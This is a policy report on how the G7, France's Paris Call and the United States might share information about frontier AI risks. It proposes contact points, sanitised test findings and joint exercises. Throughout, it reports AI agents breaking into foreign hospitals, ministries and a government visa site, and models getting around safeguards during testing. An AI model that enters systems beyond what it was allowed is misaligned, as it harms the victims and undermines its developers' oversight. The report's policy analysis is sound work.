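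Whether the group would be bureaucratic depends on its design. Four channels already exist, and a fifth that met every month and required papers would take up the time of people who should be dealing with attacks. A telephone call that officials make only when an AI agent has crossed a border would take almost no time, and might save several ministries from working out who is in charge.

The American preference for its own approach is harder to answer, because the United States often hears from its own developers first and so has less to gain. It would still benefit from reports by foreign victims, who may notice an American company's agent before the company does. In 2026 it also co-operated on narrower subjects, taking part in the G7's financial exercises and helping to write the guidance on listing an AI system's components. So the refusal seems to concern a general arrangement for frontier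 models rather than all G7 work on AI security.

Waiting a few weeks for a national assessment is reasonable, but waiting for one with no deadline is much less so. The United States has not published a deadline for its assessment.

The other six could go ahead outside the formal G7, and they would still have several good testing institutes and reports from victims in their own countries. But they would lack the US government's test results and might lose access to the models. Anthropic had to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models, offline to comply with the order in June, as KSAT reported. A similar order could stop foreign officials from testing an American model even if its developer wanted their help.

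### The Paris Call of 9 November

A few days after the refusal became public, Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting led to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that companies signed alongside governments. It contains three sets of commitments.

**Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers promise to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include testing methods and stress-test results. They single out risks including cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control.

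**Responsibility.** Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models under their control, including "during training and internal use". Most of the 2026 break-ins occurred at these stages. Governments recognise that their laws need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

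The signatories promise to work on information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They want to classify incidents in the same way and promptly share information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and signs that serious harm may follow. Governments also promise confidential whistleblower channels so that employees can report dangers without fear of retaliation.

The early-warning section is the closest to what France wanted from the G7. It covers exchanges among companies, among governments, and between the two. If developers and governments followed it, an Australian agency would hear about an intruding agent within days instead of after 84 days. But the signatories only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and did not set up an alert system. This leaves the main question unresolved, as the G7 had.

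The commitment to outside testing is also loose. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that gives outsiders a week with a finished model could continue to do so.

### Who signed, and what the signatures are worth

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies it lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

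*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The discrepancy matters because the Dutch list includes four of the seven G7 countries and Stanciuc's includes only two.

Germany, Italy and the United States appear on neither list. Black Forest Labs, a German company, and Domyn, an Italian one, made a promise that their governments did not. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but his government did not sign. China, Google and Meta also did not join.

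The French AI safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak. Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The Canadian technology site BetaKit writes that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce their commitments, or how much these can achieve without the United States and China.

The critics are right about enforcement, because the declaration provides for no inspector, penalty or deadline. Developers promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this commits them to almost nothing in a country with no such standards.

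The declaration is still useful because developers signed it alongside governments. If one of OpenAI's agents gets into a Norwegian ministry's computer systems and the company takes three months to report it, Norway can point to the commitment they both signed.

France could make the declaration more useful without negotiating a new text. It could ask each signatory to name one person who will answer urgent calls, then publish how many have named someone. The declaration is open to new signatories, so Germany and Italy could join at any time.

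### What happened after the refusal

The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November, with the United States present, and issued a joint declaration. According to Notizie.it's *G7 Esteri a Parigi*, the declaration proposes better ways to prevent, respond to and share information about "hybrid" activities, such as cyber attacks, sabotage and foreign interference. It lists AI only among its other priorities.

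All seven governments were therefore willing to endorse information sharing on cyber threats in the same month the American refusal became public. Governments can agree more easily about hostile foreign actors than about the products of American companies. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital by mistake, that is not a hybrid attack, but the hospital may not know whether it is facing one.

Le Hénanff said France would return to the talks in December and meanwhile pursue the issue in Europe with the help of INESIA and Inria, the French public research institute for digital science. EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

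By early December there was no public sign that the G7 talks had resumed. The White House was working on its own voluntary accord with AI companies, and on 3 December it announced dates for external auditors and board reviews, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. France has little time left to revive the talks, because it hands the G7 presidency to the United States at the end of the month. The United States, which declined to join the proposed group, will then decide whether the group stays on the agenda.

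### A small group of allies or a wider venue

A G7 group would be small enough to discuss sensitive results, but the United States could hold it up, and most victims' countries would not be members. Each alternative solves only part of the problem.

| Venue | Who takes part | What it could do best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level G7 group | Seven governments and the EU | Discuss secret test results and respond to emergencies | Countries such as Australia and South Korea are outside it |
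| International network of testers | Government testing bodies, including the American one | Make test results comparable | No role in emergencies |
| G20 | Large economies, including China, India and the United States | Agree on a short rule for warning other countries | Little trust between some members |
| United Nations | Nearly every country | Give a rule worldwide support | Slow, and unsuitable for secrets |

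The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the most promising place for work on testing, because it already includes the United States and its members employ the people who would do the work. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The G7 ministers made plans in May to involve the network's members in their discussions on risk assessments, and signatories of the Paris Call want to use the network to make evaluation methods and results more accessible to other countries.

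But testers who use the same method do not necessarily share their results. A member that finds a model can break into industrial control systems may tell only its own government. The network also cannot order a developer to switch off an agent. It would be a good technical partner for a high-level group but could not replace one.

Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It has one of the strongest government testing institutes and, according to the Dutch list, signed the Paris Call. It would therefore be well placed to sponsor a modest G20 text, perhaps a promise by governments to warn each other when a company on their territory discovers that its agent has entered a foreign system. Solomon's conversations with G20 countries suggest that at least Canada would be interested.

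Taking the proposal to the G20 would not avoid the American objections, because the United States is also a member and the G20 also works by consensus. Britain would have more success proposing a single rule about warnings than a new body, which the White House could again call bureaucratic.

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, and the Paris Call cites that meeting as part of the groundwork for co-operation. The UN could give a voice to poorer countries, whose hospitals and ministries can be hacked as easily as Canadian ones and are less likely to have staff who would notice an intruder. However, the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and the UN has far too many members to keep shared information secret.

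The best arrangement is probably several venues, chosen by how sensitive the information is. Allies can compare dangerous test results in private, the network can improve the tests, and a much larger group can agree to exchange basic warnings. This would be less tidy than a single organisation, but governments could start with whichever part they found easiest.

### What China's absence costs and what it makes easier

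At Évian, Gomez alluded to the United States and China as the only two major AI powers. A group without China would therefore lack one of the two countries it most needs to hear from. If an agent running on a Chinese model entered a Canadian hospital's computer systems, Canadian officials might not have anyone to call who could identify the account or stop the agent.

The opposite case could be more dangerous. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese electricity network during a test that has gone wrong. Chinese officials would see an intruder from the United States and might reasonably conclude that the US government had sent it. A short, credible warning from Washington could prevent a serious crisis, but the G7 could not deliver one unless somebody had arranged beforehand whom to contact in Beijing.

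China's absence also makes it harder to agree on limits. Any developer that faces a costly safety rule can argue that Chinese competitors will ignore it, and G7 governments have no easy way to check.

On the other hand, the members of a small group could discuss which model is best at finding flaws in banking software, or which safeguards testers have defeated, without giving that information to a rival's intelligence services. Some G7 plans are meant to keep advanced AI away from China, and members could not negotiate these with Chinese officials present. At Évian, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed co-operation on access to models and a trade in chips that excluded China, as The Next Web reported. The "trusted partners" scheme that the leaders discussed would let allies use American models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to Japan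 Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

The exclusion is therefore sensible for model access and detailed test results, but much less so for urgent warnings. The Soviet Union and the United States both joined the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents during the Cold War, and neither had to reveal how its weapons worked. A warning about an AI agent could likewise leave out how the agent works. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. If it works, it could cover the most dangerous cases between them, but Canada and Japan would still need Washington to pass on what it learned.

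## How the United States could strengthen or block the sharing of AI risk information

The United States has more control than any other G7 member over what governments can learn about frontier AI. Most of the leading developers are American companies. The US government can test their models, question their staff and decide which foreigners may use their products. It can also delay a G7 text, and it takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027.

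### Where American influence comes from

The greatest source of US influence is jurisdiction. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are all headquartered in the United States, where Congress, the courts and federal agencies can order them to hand over information. If Congress required developers to tell a federal office within a day whenever one of their agents broke into someone else's computer, the office would have reports to share with Australia or Japan. Other governments can set rules for models that these companies sell in their markets, as the EU has, but they have much less power over a model that a company is still testing in California.

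The US government can also get developers to act without a law. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials had immediately told the company to help the affected organisations patch their systems. A developer that wants federal contracts would find it hard to refuse such a request.

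The Commerce Department's CAISI gives the US government detailed knowledge of what AI models can do. It tests them in partnership with developers and represents the United States in the international network of government testers. In late 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports on the results. But developers co-operate voluntarily, so CAISI could lose their trust, and perhaps its early access to their models, if it passed their secrets to foreign officials without asking.

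The G7 and the OECD normally work by consensus, so an American objection can stop a joint text in either. Objections are most effective against new projects. The United States would have to persuade other members to abolish the OECD's existing company questionnaire and incident criteria.

The United States is also the OECD's largest contributor. In recent years it has paid roughly a fifth of the core budget, which members divide largely by the size of their economies. Its larger share gives it no extra votes, but a late or reduced payment would force the OECD to make cuts, and it might cut a news monitor for AI incidents before economic statistics. For AI security, money is probably the weakest form of American influence, because the OECD mainly lacks confidential information from companies and governments, and a larger budget would not make them provide it.

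### American policy from 2023 to 2025

The Biden administration supported the Hiroshima process. On 30 October 2023, the day the G7 published the code of conduct, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their safety tests. The code only encouraged companies to share such results. Under the order, the US government could rely on receiving them and could have used them to warn allies. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

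The Trump administration set out its own approach in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan lists the OECD and the G7 among the international bodies that have proposed rules or strategies for AI. The administration supported co-operation between like-minded countries but complained that too many of these efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas", or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. The plan does not name the Hiroshima code. The complaint about China can hardly apply to the G7 or the OECD, since China belongs to neither.

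The plan directed the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in these bodies to "vigorously advocate" approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It did not call for the United States to leave them. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, commented in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that the passage was a change of tone more than of policy, because the United States had long been sceptical of enforceable international rules on AI. He also pointed out that the United States had itself proposed vague codes, including one on military AI.

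The administration was more practical about incidents at home, with three recommendations:

- CAISI and its parent agency should work with industry to include AI in the standards, procedures and equipment of incident response teams.
- The federal cyber agency should add AI to its response playbooks, and agencies' security chiefs should consult their AI chiefs and CAISI.
- The defence, homeland security and intelligence departments should encourage responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

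The three recommendations would help an American hospital more than a Canadian one, because none of them mentions warning another government. The plan's recommendations on CAISI's tests also do not include sharing the results with allies. CNAS researcher Morgan Peirce thought even the domestic measures were insufficient, because public agencies and companies mostly exchanged information when they should also have been planning and training together before an incident.

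The plan is a poor guide to whether the administration would share a particular warning, such as an urgent telephone call about a stolen password, because the plan shows hostility only to regulation and loosely worded codes.

### The June 2026 access order and the "trusted partners"

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order with national security measures for the most advanced models. The order imposed no mandatory rules on the leading developers, according to Scott (2026) in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*. The next week the administration took the much more drastic step of telling Anthropic to block foreigners from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

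The ban covered all non-U.S. citizens, including those living in the United States, so Anthropic had to suspend access for all its customers, according to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul IA se reunesc la summitul G7*, which relays an Associated Press report. The government cited a national security concern but did not specify it.

The concern was plausible, because an attacker could use Mythos to break into the systems it was meant to protect. But a bank in Frankfurt needs the same model to find flaws in its own systems before attackers do. An order that covers every foreigner blocks foreign attackers, the bank, and any foreign government testers who want to measure how dangerous the model is.

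The order led the G7 leaders at Évian to discuss the "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models. The Straits Times reported that the partners could be countries or companies. The leaders left Évian without agreeing on a scheme, and there is no public sign that governments have since decided who would qualify, who would choose the partners or whether Washington could withdraw access at short notice.

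Even a working scheme would have covered only access to the model, and sharing information about its risks needs a separate arrangement. A trusted French bank could have used Mythos to search its own software for flaws, but the French government would not automatically have learned what CAISI had discovered about the model.

### What allies fear about depending on Washington

Zach Meyers, research director at CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the episode showed that Europe, Canada and others could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that countries would be wrong not to learn from the disruption, according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. He wanted them to rely less on a small number of AI providers so that they would depend less on American decisions.

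In the first week of June, before the order, the EU and Canada had published plans to invest in their own computing infrastructure. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe could not risk depending on others for technology that keeps its hospitals running and its power grids stable. At Évian she was more conciliatory, telling the leaders that both sides would gain if the EU could use the best models, because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected.

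If Japan relied on Washington for warnings about dangerous AI agents, a future president could stop the warnings during a trade dispute. American officials might also delay a warning to spare a company embarrassment. Because of these risks, Japan would need a second source, such as its own testing institute or direct contact with each developer.

Vivek Chilukuri and Geoff Gertz anticipated this in two CNAS comments from 2025. Chilukuri wrote that talk of American "dominance" fit poorly with the aim of getting allies to build on American technology, and that partnerships respecting their sovereignty would work better than expecting them to be dependent. Gertz wrote that trade policy had already made partners question whether they could trust the United States. The June order gave partners a more direct reason to question this.

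### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In autumn 2026 the administration moved towards closer oversight of developers at home. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it cannot be enforced in court. It still has a clear advantage over the OECD's questionnaire because it includes Meta and xAI, which have never reported to the OECD.

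On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton to co-ordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, around 1 February 2027. Clayton said a central priority was establishing a timely and comprehensive process for companies to report incidents and for industry and government to respond. He said the Force was considering mandatory reporting. He also said developers could not blame an autonomous agent, because "If your product does that, you are responsible."

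This is close to what France wanted from its G7 group, except that the information would go to Washington. The Force planned to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The published list did not mention foreign governments. A separate Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, will work with Clayton to stop foreign states, criminals and fraudsters from manipulating American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

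For allies, the most important detail of a federal reporting rule is whether it would let officials share reports with foreign governments. California's law does not list foreign governments among the possible recipients. A federal rule could fix this with one clause allowing officials to warn any government whose systems an AI agent had probably entered. Adding the clause now would be easier than persuading companies to accept it after years of reporting under different terms.

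A general reporting duty would probably need an act of Congress. Democrats won majorities there in November, according to Engadget. Until Congress passes such a law, the government could require reporting in its contracts with developers. That would be faster, but it would not cover companies that do not sell to the government.

The United States has not said whether the Force's recommendations are the assessment it asked the other G7 members to wait for. If they are, the other members should have their answer about a month into the American presidency of the G7.

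### The incident channel with China

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel between their governments for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models.

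A call through the channel could stop either government from mistaking a stray AI agent for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either side would currently assure the other that no attack was under way.

The governments have not published the details the channel needs to work. A week after Bessent's speech, nobody had said who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for better communication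 on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but this shared aim does not settle what counts as an incident.

China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A hotline that depends on good relations is least reliable when relations are bad, which is when the two sides need it most. They could reduce this risk by having technical staff run the AI channel and by testing it every month, making it a routine that neither side would gain much by interrupting.

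The channel also makes it less likely that the United States refused the French proposal because it opposes all international sharing of AI incidents. An administration with that view would not have offered prompt notice to its main rival. It seems to object more to standing groups and broad frameworks than to warnings. Allies could therefore ask for the same promise that China received. Washington may already warn its close allies through intelligence channels, but it has made no comparable public commitment to the other six G7 members.

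### Five practical options

The United States could start each of the five arrangements below with one or two allies. Some draw on published proposals, cited below. The rest of their design, including how each would work among allies, is this report's own suggestion.

| Option | What the US would supply | What it would receive | Law or secrecy in the way | Does it need G7 consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
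| 24-hour contact point | Basic facts about an agent that has entered a foreign system | Early reports from foreign victims and agencies | No general federal duty for developers to report | No |
| Sanitised CAISI findings | Summaries of dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | Results from allied testers | Trade secrets and classified results | No |
| Common incident form | Reports that use the OECD's criteria | Reports it can compare with its own | Limits on sending companies' reports abroad | Only for a joint promise to use it |
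| Joint exercises | Developers' security teams and federal responders | Tested contacts and knowledge of allies' procedures | Companies' reluctance to reveal weaknesses | Only for an official G7 exercise |
| Access for allied testers | Permission to test American models before release | Independent checks and extra testing capacity | Access orders, export controls and developers' consent | No |

#### A 24-hour contact point

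The United States could name one office to receive and make urgent calls about AI agents. If a developer discovered at 2 a.m. that its agent had entered a Japanese port's computers, it would call the office, and the duty officer would take down the basic facts and pass them to a counterpart in Tokyo. A written report could follow the next day.

Calls to the United States would be just as useful. The Japanese port might notice the intruder first, and its logs could help American officials work out whose agent it was. Hugging Face had no quick way to do this in July.

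The G7 countries have done something similar for computer crime. Their justice and interior ministers met in Washington in December 1997, when the group included Russia, and agreed to create a network of contacts available at all hours. Police use it to ask colleagues abroad to preserve electronic evidence before someone deletes it. The ministers gave the work to existing offices, so the network needed hardly any bureaucracy. Dozens of other countries have since joined.

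Secrecy is a minor obstacle, but the office could only pass on what developers told it. Until Congress creates a duty to report, the government could ask the six companies that signed the White House accord to promise to call the office within hours of discovering a risk.

#### Sanitised CAISI findings

CAISI could remove sensitive details from a test result and share the rest with allied governments. Suppose it finds that a new model can break into a common type of factory controller in three out of ten attempts. The full report would contain the testers' instructions to the model, the flaw the model used and the safeguards it got around. Allies might receive only a warning that models can now attack this type of controller without expert help, and advice that factories disconnect it from the internet.

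A German factory, for example, could act on a short version of an AI risk report the same afternoon. Someone who stole the short version would learn much less than from the full report, but would still get some idea of where to look for weaknesses. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could give a more detailed version to testers in countries with strong security, and leave the model's name out of the version everyone else receives.

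In 2025, Shamir and Khullar proposed related measures, urging the G7 to do joint research on evaluating models and to share intelligence on attacks that use AI. They argued that such co-operation makes AI adoption more secure among allies without anyone losing a competitive advantage. They were too optimistic about competition, because a finding can reveal that one company's safeguards are worse than its rivals', but sanitising findings before sharing them should remove most of that problem.

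Sharing details of a model's flaws with allies is legally harder than issuing a warning. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority, so CAISI would need each developer's permission in advance, ideally in the agreement that lets it test the model. Someone would also have to decide when the danger to allies outweighs an intelligence service's wish to keep a flaw for its own use.

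#### A common incident form

The Force is already designing a reporting process, so it could include the OECD's compulsory criteria from the start, plus the date, country, AI system and company. American officials could then check whether an Italian report involves the same model or method of attack as an American one.

Shamir and Khullar also recommended that companies build on the G7 code to co-ordinate their disclosures. A shared form is a modest way to do this, and the United States could adopt the OECD's published criteria without another vote.

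American officials helped lead the OECD's work on incidents, so Washington could fairly present the criteria as partly its own, though the administration might dislike using a form from a body it has criticised. American companies would also have to describe the same incident several times if every country designed a different form.

#### Joint exercises

Peirce recommended that the federal government and industry write joint response playbooks and hold regular exercises with AI scenarios. Allies could join some of the exercises. The G7's financial authorities have already approved exercises on frontier AI, but hospitals, ports and power companies need practice too.

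A first exercise could involve only the United States, Japan and one developer. The organisers would invent a case in which an AI agent had entered a Japanese hospital's computer systems, then measure how long the developer took to identify the account behind it, stop the agent and give the hospital a list of what it had opened. The exercise would use no real patient files or secret test results.

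Developers would take a risk by joining an exercise. If it showed that a company needed nine hours to stop an AI agent, a competitor might tell customers and a regulator might ask why. To reduce that risk, the organisers could keep each company's times confidential and publish only the lessons, but they should still tell the company's own government if the result was alarming.

#### Access for allied testers

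The United States could promise to exempt named testers at allied institutes from future access orders. The exemption would be much narrower than the "trusted partners" scheme discussed at Évian, since perhaps a few dozen people would qualify. They could work on the developer's servers, so no copy of the model would leave the country, and the developer could record everything they did.

In return, CAISI would get second opinions. A British team might try an attack that the Americans had not considered, and a Japanese team might find that a model that behaves safely in English gives dangerous answers in Japanese. If two institutes independently reached the same result, officials could be more confident in it before asking a company to delay a release.

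The exemption for foreign testers has to be in place before the next order restricting access. The June restriction came so suddenly that Anthropic cut off everyone's access, and a foreign tester halfway through an experiment would have had to stop. Developers would also have to agree to the arrangement, because an exemption would only allow them to give testers access, not require it.

### The case for American leadership

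The United States could learn about attacks earlier. AI agents from American companies may enter systems anywhere in the world, and the foreign victim may notice before the developer does. A victim in Brazil or Poland is more likely to contact the US government if it expects a useful answer. Providing one is in the American interest, since an agent that enters a Polish bank could enter an American one the next day.

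American security also depends on foreign computers. American banks exchange payments with European ones, and American forces use ports and power supplies in Japan and Germany. If the US government knows that a model can attack a port's control system but does not tell the port, it leaves American ships there exposed.

By leading, the United States would also gain more influence over standards. In the Action Plan, the administration wanted other countries to adopt American standards along with American technology. If the United States had a working incident form and a duty officer, many governments without their own would probably copy them. If it stays out, companies may describe incidents in whatever way the European Union requires.

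Finally, a disaster abroad could hurt the American AI industry. CNAS researcher Janet Egan compared AI with nuclear energy, where a few major accidents undid decades of progress. If an American AI agent shut down a foreign hospital, American voters might be as alarmed as if it had happened at home.

### The case for restraint

A detailed test report can reveal a developer's methods as well as a model's dangers. Some G7 governments support companies that compete with American developers, and their officials might be tempted to pass on what they learn. Even an honest official could later take that knowledge to a job with a competitor. American developers might respond by giving CAISI less access, which would leave every government worse informed.

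Vulnerabilities are a still more serious problem, because a leak could help criminals before anyone had fixed the flaw. The danger rises with the number of recipients. In an invented example, each government has a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of governments

If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking shared information, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15% for the seven G7 countries and the EU, and about 54% for the 38 members of the OECD. The real chances are unknown and would differ between countries, but the risk grows with the number of recipients, so officials might trust a small group and still refuse to share information with a large one.

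Developers also fear foreign regulators. If the United States told the European Commission about a dangerous failure, the Commission could use the warning to open a case and fine the developer. Developers would then have a reason to tell the US government less. Recipients could promise to use warnings only for defence, but it would be hard to prove that a later investigation was unrelated to a warning.

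The last objection is that committees act much more slowly than attackers. A call between two officials who know each other could be much faster than a meeting of eight delegations. On this view, the American preference for bilateral arrangements is a reasonable way to protect people quickly.

### Disagreements about fact and about priorities

Several of these disputes are about facts that governments could check:

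- whether foreign victims and testers would tell the United States anything it did not already know;
- how often shared information leaks from a small group of allies;
- whether European regulators would open cases because of an American warning;
- whether a group could pass on a warning within hours.

A one-year trial of sharing warnings with three or four countries would answer most of these questions. The participants could count the warnings sent in each direction, record how long each one took and note any leaks. If the United States received no useful foreign warnings during the year, that would be fairly good evidence that it had little to gain from the arrangement. The absence of leaks would not prove that the system was secure.

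Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. One official may think that protecting a foreign hospital justifies exposing an American company to a fine, while another may think the government's first duty is to American industry. They may also disagree about how much of America's technical lead to risk for a safer alliance. Allies must choose their priorities too, and some will pay for a second source of information even if it is worse than the American one.

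There are strong reasons not to circulate full test results among dozens of governments, but only weak reasons to withhold basic warnings, which reveal almost nothing about the model. A late warning could also hurt the company more through lawsuits than an early one would through embarrassment. Washington could therefore reasonably share its most sensitive findings with only a few allies while promising to warn any country that an American AI agent had entered.

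### The American presidency in 2027

As chair, the United States will set the G7's agenda and can issue chair's statements, as France did in October. It could use one to announce an American contact point and invite the other members to name theirs.

Because the administration dislikes bureaucracy, it could start with the contact points alone. It could ask for names at the first meeting of digital officials, call every number without notice before the leaders' summit, and report how many people answered. It should invite Australia and South Korea, which have capable governments and could easily be the next victims. France could support this even though it proposed more.

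Terminology could cause needless trouble. Trump has ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while the G7 and OECD texts all use the older term. American diplomats may ask for the new term in every draft, and the other members may refuse. The United States and China avoided this problem by publishing separate accounts of their dialogue, in which the White House wrote "SI" and Beijing wrote "AI". G7 members could likewise use different terms in their own versions of a list of telephone numbers, but a joint declaration requires a single agreed text.

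As chair, the United States could also end the G7's discussion of AI security without vetoing anything, by leaving the subject off the agenda, holding no meeting of digital ministers on it and inviting nobody to present a plan. The OECD would continue to publish company reports, and Britain could raise warnings in the G20. But the other six G7 members would have no chair's statement to object to or American text to amend, so they would have to organise any new arrangement themselves.
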